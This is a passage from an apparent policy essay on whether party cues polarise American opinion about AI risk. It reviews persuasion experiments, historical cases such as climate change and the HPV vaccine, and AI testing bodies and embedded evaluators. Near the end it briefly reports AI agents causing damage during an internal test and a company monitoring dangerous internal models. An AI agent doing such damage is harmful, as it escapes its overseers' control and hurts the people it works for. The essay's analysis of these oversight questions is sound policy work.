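Ten years later, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) came to a different conclusion in an experiment with 4,531 Democrats and Republicans, covering 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. They varied whether people read a message and whether they learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often changed people's views more than the message did, but the message was about as persuasive whether or not they were told that their leader disagreed with it.

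Part of the conflict disappears once one separates how far a party cue shifts opinion from whether it stops people from considering arguments. Suppose half of Republicans support mandatory tests for frontier models when they see neither a cue nor an argument. Support is 35% among those who hear only that Trump opposes the tests, and 55% among those who read only a good argument for them. If people treat the cue and the argument as separate pieces of information, support among those who get both will be about 40%. If the cue makes them ignore the argument, it will be 35%. Most Republicans who get both end up opposed either way, so a researcher who looked only at their final opinions would conclude that they had followed their party and ignored the argument. One has to compare all four groups to see whether the argument still had an effect.

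Cohen's results are mostly about the size of the effect, so they are compatible with those of Tappin and colleagues. The 2013 experiment is harder to reconcile with theirs, because it did test whether arguments lost their force. The results may differ because its participants had to weigh two opposing arguments. Someone unsure which argument is better may follow the party, whereas someone who reads a single message has less to choose between. The number of topics may matter too, since a result from two issues could depend on something peculiar to them. Running the 2013 design on two dozen issues, with named leaders, would show which explanation is right.

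It may also matter whether politicians or ordinary people appear to be divided. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) found that news stories about a polarised public made people's own positions more moderate, although they came to dislike the other party more. Readers learn which side to join when they hear that politicians are far apart, but they may not want to join in a bitter split among ordinary people. News stories about AI often describe both kinds of division at once.

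NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that clear information about a policy weakened party influence, but encouraging people to think harder did not measurably weaken it. This makes sense if people use party cues to guess what an unfamiliar policy involves, because information replaces the guess. A voter who knows that a bill would cover only the few largest developers has less need to infer its burden from who supports it.

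Asking people to be accurate may work better than asking them to make an effort. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook found that explicitly asking people to form an accurate opinion affected how strongly their party commitment shaped their judgment of an energy law. Support from across the parties also made a difference, but a bipartisan consensus did not have the same effect. If the same is true of AI, voters may be able to judge a bill such as the FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party, on its contents without the parties' leaders first agreeing on it.

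### Nanotechnology and the dispute over motivated reasoning

Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition predicts that people can divide over a new technology without a cue from any politician. Kahan and colleagues (2009) tested this with about 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some read a balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, and others read nothing.

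The researchers estimated that, among people who read nothing, 61% of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism thought the benefits outweighed the risks, as did 61% of those who favoured equality and community. Reading the same balanced account moved these figures to 86% and 23% respectively, a gap of 63 points.

Random assignment shows that the text caused the division, but not why. Researchers can't randomly assign people's outlooks, which are correlated with other things, such as beliefs about earlier technologies. Someone who thinks industry concealed the dangers of asbestos may reasonably take a mention of possible health risks more seriously than someone who thinks activists exaggerated the dangers of pesticides. Whether benefits "outweigh" risks is also partly a value judgement, so two people could agree on every fact in the account and still answer differently.

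In a review of research on climate change, Druckman and McGrath (2019) argued that most experiments cannot distinguish people who are defending an identity from people who merely trust different sources. Evidence that Kahan took to support his theory of identity defense may therefore fit an explanation based on differences in whom people trust equally well.

Other researchers questioned Kahan's prediction that the best reasoners are the most biased. The prediction rested partly on an experiment in which he and three colleagues gave 1,111 adults a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% improved with the cream, compared with 84% without it, although the raw counts make the cream look successful. In another version, similar numbers described crime in cities with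 and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin cream table correctly. With the handgun table, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this advantage was larger for them than for people who were bad with numbers.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) looked for the same pattern in a large, nationally representative sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Alexander Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) draws on many experiments to argue that when people with opposed politics receive the same information, their views usually shift in the same direction and by similar amounts, rather than moving apart as views on nanotechnology did.

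These results leave much less support for the claim that people become more divided *because* they reason well, and they suggest that the nanotechnology result is unusual. They do not rule out that identity sometimes distorts judgement. Skilled reasoners may still hold more divided opinions about the climate, as Kahan found, for instance because they follow politics and hear more cues. The claim that a balanced report on loss of control would divide Americans needs evidence from studies of opinion about AI.

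In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Some had first read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, but on average these people still moved towards the correction. Politicians who accuse safety testers of bias might similarly make the testers' reports less persuasive to voters, although a chatbot's reputation may be easier to damage than that of an established institution.

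Bolsen and Druckman (2015) studied messages that cast doubt on the science of fracking and of carbon nanotubes. Warning people beforehand to ignore these messages counteracted their effect, as did correcting the messages afterwards.

### What experiments on AI have tested

Most experiments on opinion about AI concern framing, the choice of which aspects of a subject to emphasise. In one experiment, conducted in May 2024 with 3,165 Americans, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, some read one on its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The article on risks lowered support for further development by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.24. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits did not lower it.

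The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so they excluded nobody from it for this reason, and the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read. The amount of text probably matters too. In an earlier experiment, 59% of people who read a single hopeful sentence supported AI development, compared with 55% of those who read a single alarming one.

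In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 participants a short text about how AI could save energy in buildings, and others a text about how much electricity AI consumes. On a scale from -100 to +100, the favourable text made expectations of AI's environmental impact 21 points more positive, and the unfavourable one made them 29 points more negative.

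The effect on opinions about policy depended on the policy. The favourable text raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15 points, perhaps because it was about saving energy in buildings. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies changed far less. It rose by about 5 points after the unfavourable text and fell by about 4 after the favourable one, though the fall could be due to chance. People can evidently change their minds a great deal about AI's effect on the environment without changing their views much on how strictly the government should regulate it, perhaps because even those who read neither text leaned towards stricter rules.

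Brodeur and colleagues also varied whether the text cited a scientist or a news article, which made almost no difference. Neither source belonged to a party, and the researchers did not record participants' party, so the result is not evidence of what would happen if the same text came from Trump or from a Democratic senator.

Messages also differ in how well they motivate people to act. In a test with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that AI's risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The risk to human existence had the least potential in every demographic group. That gives campaigners a reason to talk about children even if they themselves fear loss of control more. But public pressure tends to produce laws that address the public's worries, and a law on chatbots for minors would not require developers to test frontier models.

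#### When one's own party misuses AI

The experiment in AI research that comes closest to testing a party cue is by Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*. In June 2024 they recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive voters, some read the same about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing.

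Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party's deception were more likely to say it violated the norms of campaigning, but they did not rate the party any lower. Jungherr and colleagues attribute this partly to partisan loyalty. That explanation is doubtful because, in their data, independents and supporters of the opposing party did not lower their ratings either, and the opposing party's supporters had good reason to. A short text about campaign tactics is probably not enough to change anyone's opinion of a whole party.

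The experiment is more informative about regulation. Before reading anything about deception, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported an immediate halt to powerful AI, which fits surveys from Joe Biden's presidency. Reading about deception made Democrats more supportive of a halt, whichever party had done the deceiving. This is hard to explain if they were mainly protecting their own party. In a separate experiment on 1,985 Americans that named no party, 38% of those who read about deceptive uses supported a halt, compared with 29% of the control group. With about 500 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 15 points.

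#### Choosing rules without party labels

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries took part, including 2,012 Americans. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

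People's choices had little to do with whether they placed themselves on the left or the right, and much more to do with how risky they thought AI was. This offers limited reassurance to anyone hoping to keep AI out of party politics, because the result combines all seven countries and Americans made up only 14% of the sample. A gap between American conservatives and liberals could disappear in the average, especially if "left" and "right" mean different things in Brazil and China. The experiment also could not randomise ideology, so its evidence on this point is correlational, like a survey's.

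Ideology may have mattered so little mainly because the proposals had no sponsors, so participants could not tell which side they were supposed to be on. The experiment measures what people want before politicians influence them, as did Cohen's control groups, in which students judged welfare programmes without knowing the parties' positions. But those students did divide by ideology, with liberals preferring the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. AI may differ from welfare because people have had less time to work out which rules suit their general outlook.

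#### A trial on identity

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is a registered trial designed to change which identity people have in mind when they think about AI. Some participants reflect on belonging to an economic group, some on belonging to a cultural group, and others on neither. All then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social problems. The trial was due to end on 1 November 2026, and its registry entry lists no results.

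If participants give the money to different causes depending on which identity they had in mind, that would support the idea that identity affects which of AI's dangers people care about. A finding of no effect would be weaker evidence, because with the planned 600 to 800 participants, the trial can reliably detect a difference in how two identity groups respond only if it is at least about half a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The trial also does not measure the effect of party identity.

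### The experiment nobody has run

The Institute for Family Studies came close to testing party cues when it randomly varied an imaginary candidate's party and position on AI. But it asked people whether they would vote for the candidate, rather than whether they had changed their minds about AI.

Researchers could study party cues without deceiving anyone by quoting Trump's own words. In September 2026 he said both that "we could put guardrails" on AI and that people were raising fears of things that "won't happen". Researchers could show one group of Republicans the first remark, another group the second and a third group neither. Half of each group would also read the same report on loss of control. Everyone would then answer separate questions about how likely the danger is and whether the government should require tests. If the remarks changed only the answers about tests, Republicans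 would be following Trump on policy while judging the danger for themselves. If the report persuaded fewer people after the second remark, the cue would be making them less responsive to evidence.

The second of these effects is much harder to detect. With 500 people in each group, a comparison of two groups that are about evenly split has a margin of error of roughly 6 points. To find out whether the report persuades fewer people after a cue, researchers must compare its effect with the cue to its effect without it. That raises the margin to about 9 points, which is larger than the full effect of many messages. A margin of 3 points would require about 4,300 people in each of the four groups, or about 17,000 Republicans in total. Tappin and colleagues kept their sample smaller by asking each person about several issues. Researchers could do the same with AI risks such as cyberattacks, job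 loss and bias.

Experiments on party cues would also have to account for what participants already know. Many Republicans have heard Trump's opinion of AI, so another reminder may do little, and the experiment would understate how much he had already influenced them. Asking about a less familiar proposal would avoid some of this problem. For example, few voters have an opinion, or know their party's position, on whether a company should wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one.

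The effect of a cue in a survey may also wear off within days, while real politicians repeat their cues for years. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms by the parties they supported. The reforms were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence that the parties caused the shift than an experiment would provide, but it suggests that people follow their parties outside experiments too. A similar study in the United States would require interviewing the same voters before and after one party changed its position on AI.

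## What happened with earlier risks

Both main American parties supported environmental protection in the 1980s, but by the 2020s it was one of the issues that most divided their voters. COVID-19 became a party issue within weeks, while nanotechnology never did. Vaccination against hepatitis B became routine, but vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV) set off a national dispute.

### How the parties separated over the environment

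In 1970 the Senate passed a major expansion of the Clean Air Act with no votes against it, and only one member of the House declined to support it. As late as 1990, another expansion passed the House by 401 to 25 and won 89 votes in the Senate. Guber (2017) notes in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* that the Republicans Mitch McConnell and Jim Inhofe backed the 1990 bill. McConnell later led the Senate's resistance to limits on carbon pollution, and in 2015 Inhofe threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

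Jeffrey Heninger tried to explain this change in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a 2024 report for AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. For voters, he relied mainly on a long-running survey that asks whether the government spends too little on the environment. According to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say it spent too little in the 1970s. Support for more spending then grew in both parties, but faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the 1980s. It reopened in the 1990s as Republican support fell. On Gallup's questions about global warming, the gap between the parties grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

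The parties had never agreed completely. Guber cites research showing that House Democrats voted for environmental laws more often than House Republicans in the 1970s, even after allowing for differences between their districts. In 1974 the sociologist Riley Dunlap and a colleague predicted that businesses would resist once they saw how much the laws would cost them. Guber calls the early support "far wider than it was deep", which is similar to the "pseudo-consensus" on AI that Jacobson and colleagues warned of.

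### Heninger's explanation and its critics

Heninger rejects explanations that would apply equally well to other countries or decades. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, seven had no significant gap between left and right on climate, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea have about as much party conflict as the United States, but very little of it concerns the environment. Belief in small government is not enough to explain the American gap either, because Republicans already held that belief under Ronald Reagan, whose administration supported the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Senate ratified it unanimously.

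Heninger concludes that the division came from people's choices about whom to work with. In the 1980s Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research, and environmentalists and climate scientists formed alliances with Democrats. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy, and found allies in conservative think tanks. But most of those think tanks took no public position on climate change until about 1996. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of the report, describes Republican politicians in the early 1990s as "still receptive".

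Two failed proposals then gave opponents something to rally against. In 1993 Bill Clinton's administration, with Gore as vice president, proposed an energy tax that exempted favoured industries but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit little carbon dioxide. In 1997 the administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions only in developed countries. The Senate had unanimously opposed any such treaty a few months earlier.

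Some supporters of climate policy also gave conservatives reason to suspect that global warming was a pretext. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, argued that even if the theory of global warming was wrong, acting on it would save energy, "so we will be doing the right thing anyway". David Sacks similarly suspects that AI companies warn of risks to promote policies they want for other reasons.

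*A Review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Heninger rules out the rival explanations he has thought of and accepts what is left. The reviewer found little evidence in the report that Republicans were receptive or that environmentalists ignored them, and asked why Gore's hearings had not divided the parties at the time. The reviewer suggested that a clash of interests may have made the split inevitable, and that it may have come in the 1990s because politicians were then first proposing policies that would seriously hurt fossil fuel companies. *Climate Change Denial & Skepticism*, a review of academic research, also emphasises industry and conservative organisations, and traces their denial to the mid-20th century, long before the alliances Heninger describes.

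Heninger's own comparison of countries gives this rival explanation some support. Six of the seven economies without a gap (France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore) produce little oil, gas or coal. The United Kingdom is the exception, but a 2015 survey found that people on the left there were more likely to call climate change a major threat. The 2021 survey may have found no British gap because it asked whether people would change how they live. The ozone treaty also fits this explanation, because it restricted a small group of chemicals, whereas a strict climate policy would shrink whole industries.

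Voting records could help decide between the explanations. If interests mattered most, Republicans from coal and oil districts should have turned against environmental laws before other Republicans did. If alliances mattered most, Republicans who had worked with environmental groups should have kept supporting those laws longer, whatever district they represented.

### Whether politicians led voters on climate

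Democrats and Republicans moved apart on climate change during the 1990s, both among voters and in Congress, which makes it hard to tell whether voters or members of Congress moved first. Researchers surveyed the public before and after the debate over the Kyoto Protocol in late 1997. Overall support for action had hardly changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans had moved away from it.

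Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 polls taken between 1986 and 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage. Changes in Republican scepticism about climate change were associated with what politicians, especially Democrats, were saying. According to Big Think, a magazine that reported on the study, the politicians' messages came before the shifts in opinion, and those shifts did not predict later messages. So politicians were probably not just repeating what voters already thought. But something else, such as a costly bill, could have provoked politicians first and voters a few months later. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on 3,000 people, which supported their view that party cues were a cause.

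Ma and Miles found a similar reaction to the opposing party in their experiments on trade.

Politicians don't shape public opinion in this way on every scientific question. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives' exposure to the news strongly predicted their doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Researchers could make the same comparison for AI. If Republicans who follow the news are much less worried about loss of control than other Republicans, but no less worried about job loss, politicians have probably shaped the first opinion more than the second.

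### Two vaccines

Hepatitis B and HPV are both viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer, and both have vaccines. In *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, Kahan and Landrum (2017) argue that Americans accepted the hepatitis B vaccine but fought over the HPV vaccine because of how each was introduced.

In most states, public health boards decide which vaccines children need for school, usually following recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Legislators do not vote on each vaccine. States began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine through this process in the 1990s, and most parents heard about it from their children's doctors.

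Merck, the manufacturer of the HPV vaccine Gardasil, wanted to establish itself before a rival company's vaccine reached the market. It made three decisions that drew attention to the vaccine:

- It asked for fast-track approval, which regulators reserve for treatments of serious diseases. Its case depended on cervical cancer, so the first approval in 2006 covered only girls and women.
- It paid for state-by-state lobbying to make the vaccine compulsory for school. The lobbying group, Women in Government, was known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.
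- It agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. Perry ordered compulsory vaccination, but after journalists uncovered the money the legislature overturned his order, and Merck ended its campaign.

Dozens of state legislatures considered making the HPV vaccine compulsory for 12-year-old girls, and many parents first heard of the vaccine through news about that political fight. Only Virginia's legislature made it compulsory. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) reported that 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the course, while hepatitis B coverage had stayed at about 90% during the dispute. Comparing these figures overstates the controversy's effect on parents' opinions, because school requirements for the hepatitis B vaccine raise vaccination rates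 even among parents who don't care either way.

Kahan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people read arguments about the HPV vaccine from invented experts whose apparent values varied. Readers became more divided when the expert who seemed to share their values argued for the side they already leaned towards, but the division disappeared when that expert argued for the other side. The Cultural Cognition Project explains that people of all outlooks were inclined to believe experts, and disagreed mainly when they saw the experts disagreeing along cultural lines.

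The two vaccines are less alike than Kahan and Landrum suggest in calling the proposals "near-identical". The CDC had recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns of both sexes since 1991. Parents of a newborn do not have to think about their child's future sex life, so the HPV vaccine might have caused a dispute however it was introduced. Still, religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose its approval as long as no law made it compulsory, which suggests that a quieter introduction was possible. Rhode Island made it compulsory in 2015 through the usual administrative process.

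The hepatitis B vaccine has since become a partisan issue too. In late 2025, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said they would be likely to recommend it for a newborn in their household, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* (2025). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary and a critic of vaccines, had replaced the CDC's vaccine advisers. That December, the new advisers voted 8–3 to stop recommending the dose at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus, according to KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025).

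Legal challenges have put that decision on hold. But the share of babies vaccinated within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026, according to *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply* (Chatlani, 2026). The decline began around 2023, so Kennedy cannot have started it.

An administrative process can keep a risk out of party politics only while politicians don't interfere with the administrators. In a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC for vaccine information had fallen 9 points within months, to 55%. Among Republicans it was 43%, even though their party was running the agency.

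### Nanotechnology and COVID-19

Bill Clinton, a Democrat, launched a national nanotechnology research programme in 2000, and George W. Bush, a Republican, signed a law in 2003 to continue it. Some writers feared that tiny machines would copy themselves until they had consumed the living world. Kahan's nanotechnology experiment suggested that even balanced information could divide people, but the parties never took opposite sides on the technology.

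Most Americans knew little about nanotechnology, and no party leader gave them a reason to have an opinion. The government mainly paid for research, so businesses had little to fear from it. Nobody knows whether Democrats and Republicans would have kept agreeing after a serious accident or a bill to license nanotechnology companies.

COVID-19 affected everyone, and the measures against it closed businesses, schools and churches. Trump issued national guidelines on social distancing on 16 March 2020. By 17 April he was calling on people to "liberate" three states whose Democratic governors had imposed restrictions. The measures became political even though governors and health officials, not legislatures, made most of the decisions.

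The Covid-19 vaccines showed the limits of a leader's influence. Trump's administration had paid for their rapid development, but when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed. The dispute also led liberals to view older vaccines, such as those against flu and measles, more favourably and conservatives to view them less favourably, although those vaccines had not changed. A party split over one danger of AI could spread to other dangers in the same way.

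### What AI has in common with these cases

The table compares the cases on who carried the message, whom the remedy threatened and who made the decision.

| Risk | Main messengers | What the remedy threatened | Who decided | Political division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Scientists, with Reagan's support | A small group of chemicals | Diplomats and the Senate | Little |
| Climate change | Scientists and, increasingly, Democrats | Fossil fuel companies | Presidents and Congress | Very large |
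| Hepatitis B, before the 2020s | Family doctors | Very little | State health boards | Little |
| HPV | The manufacturer, campaigners and the news media | Parents' authority and traditional views about sex | State legislatures | Large |
| Nanotechnology | Scientists | Very little | Mostly research agencies | Little |
| COVID-19 | The president, governors and health officials | Businesses, schools and churches | Governors and health officials | Very large |

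The risks that divided people all had a remedy that threatened something a powerful group cared about. This was not always money. The HPV vaccine's manufacturer wanted it to be compulsory, and the resistance came from people defending their values. Which institution made the decision is a less reliable predictor of division. Health officials made the decisions about both hepatitis B and COVID-19, but only COVID-19 divided people. The Senate agreed on the ozone treaty but not on Kyoto.

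Strict rules for frontier models would threaten some powerful companies, and some opponents of climate policy now oppose AI regulation too. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025) describes lobbying by a conservative political network that also spent $20 million promoting Trump's 2025 budget law, which cut tax credits for clean energy.

Fossil fuel companies organised against climate policy, whereas some leading AI companies are asking for regulation. In this respect AI is more like the HPV vaccine. Merck, its maker, campaigned for a law that would have increased its sales, and the discovery of its payments discredited the campaign. The vaccine still worked, and an AI company's warning can also be true even if the company profits from it. Unlike vaccines, AI has no equivalent of the family doctor, an expert people have chosen for themselves and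 already trust.

Climate change is a poor guide to AI for at least two reasons. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, while AI researchers disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, so someone who doubts that risk is not rejecting a scientific consensus. The timescales also differ. According to Resources, the magazine of an environmental research organisation, the worst effects of climate change are decades or centuries away, whereas some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within years. AI policy may not have the more than thirty years that climate policy has had to recover from the party split of the 1990s.

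In 2024 Heninger thought that AI safety resembled environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, before the parties divided. The parties have now divided on some questions about AI. In September 2026 they were 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast, a wider gap than Gallup found in its first poll on climate change in 1997. The gap over whether AI will harm the country was only 5 points.

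### The limits of six cases

There are too few cases to show which feature matters most. Even if each of the three features in the table could take only two values, there would be eight possible combinations, more than the number of cases. The risks also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as how many people they affected and how hostile the parties already were to each other.

Researchers also picked these cases because of how they had turned out. Suppose that 100 new risks arise and 40 of them lead to a fight in a legislature. Ten of those 40 become partisan, as do two of the other 60. Someone who studied only the 12 partisan risks would find a legislative fight in 10 of the cases and might conclude that such fights usually make a risk partisan, although three-quarters of the fights did not. A better study would start from a list made without regard to the outcome, such as every new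 technology that Congress held a hearing on between 1970 and 2010.

People also disagree about how much harm partisanship does. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* argues that it made environmentalists less effective. Congress passed far more major environmental laws from the 1960s to the 1980s than it has since. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents also began to undo each other's work. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it and Joe Biden rejoined it. Partisanship may not fully explain the decline in new laws, because earlier Congresses had already passed the most important ones.

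Clean energy is the main counterexample. Although the parties are bitterly divided over the climate, nearly 80% of planned electricity projects in the United States involve solar or wind power, according to DeSmog. A party that controls Congress and the presidency can also act alone, as Democrats did in 2022 when they passed large tax credits for clean energy with no Republican votes. Republicans cut those credits three years later, so the division made the policy less durable but did not prevent it.

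Solar and wind power could keep growing partly because they had become cheap enough for companies to profit from them under either party. Some AI safety work has the same advantage, since customers will pay for an agent that does not delete their files. But most people who would benefit from preventing an AI botnet are not the developer's customers, so developers earn less from that work. Resources points out that Congress has never adopted a carbon price, which costs companies money without giving them a product to sell. A compulsory wait before using a new model to build the next one would have the same political disadvantage.

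## Bodies that test AI systems

The testing bodies with the best access to frontier models depend on the companies' consent, and the federal government's testing centre answers to the president's appointees. Neither arrangement is likely to satisfy both Republicans and Democrats for long. People who distrust different sources can still change their views in the same direction if they trust the same investigators, so it matters who appoints and funds a testing body, what it can examine and who can stop it from publishing.

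### The federal testing centre

The federal testing centre has had three names in three years. Under Joe Biden, the Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

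Carvao (2025) saw the first name change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation took the survival of the institute's core mission as a sign of bipartisan support, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Both readings fit Lutnick's instructions. The centre kept its agreements with companies and went on testing models, but he told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and did not list loss of control.

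The centre has since lost much of its independence. In spring 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, left after four days, reportedly under pressure, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has run the centre since then, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

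In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented Trump's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The pause may not have covered everything, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. By November, officials at the centre were informally reporting to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while defenders thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

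The government also keeps its rules for reviewing models secret. It finalised a voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". In June the government had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market until the company improved their security. The decision may have been sound, but without published criteria or results, outsiders can't tell whether the danger or Trump's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its products mattered more.

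Both parties in Congress support the centre. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, up from $10 million now. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Five days after the vote, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish research again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

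It is easier to support a testing body than to accept its findings. Budd praised the centre's reports on security flaws in Chinese models, which embarrass neither American party. A better test of whether the parties accept its findings would be a public report that an American model was too dangerous to release, or that a danger Democrats had campaigned on was negligible.

### Britain's institute and the international report

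Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with about eight times the budget. A Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it. In February 2025, four months before Lutnick also dropped the word "Safety", Labour changed it to "Security" and said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Narrowing the institute's work probably removed some political objections, but it left bias and freedom of speech to others.

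The British institute tests models under voluntary agreements, so a company could refuse to be tested. It reports to British ministers, who gain nothing from helping either American party. That might make its findings more credible to Americans who distrust their own government, though others will dislike taking advice from a foreign one. In a 2025 Pew survey, Republicans trusted the European Union much less than the United States to regulate AI.

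The International AI Safety Report summarises published research and describes where experts disagree. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit in Britain, and a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes it. The report can help a legislator learn what is known, but because the researchers don't test models themselves, it can't settle a dispute about a model whose details only its developer has seen.

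### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how well its staff monitor the model. Apollo is itself an evaluator and wanted embedded access, so it had an interest in the argument. But the July attack supports it, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test inside the company.

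In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, nearly the same access as its own employees. Six of them received company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require what it describes as narrow redactions.

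METR's first report under this kind of access shows how much redaction can still matter. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The team put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

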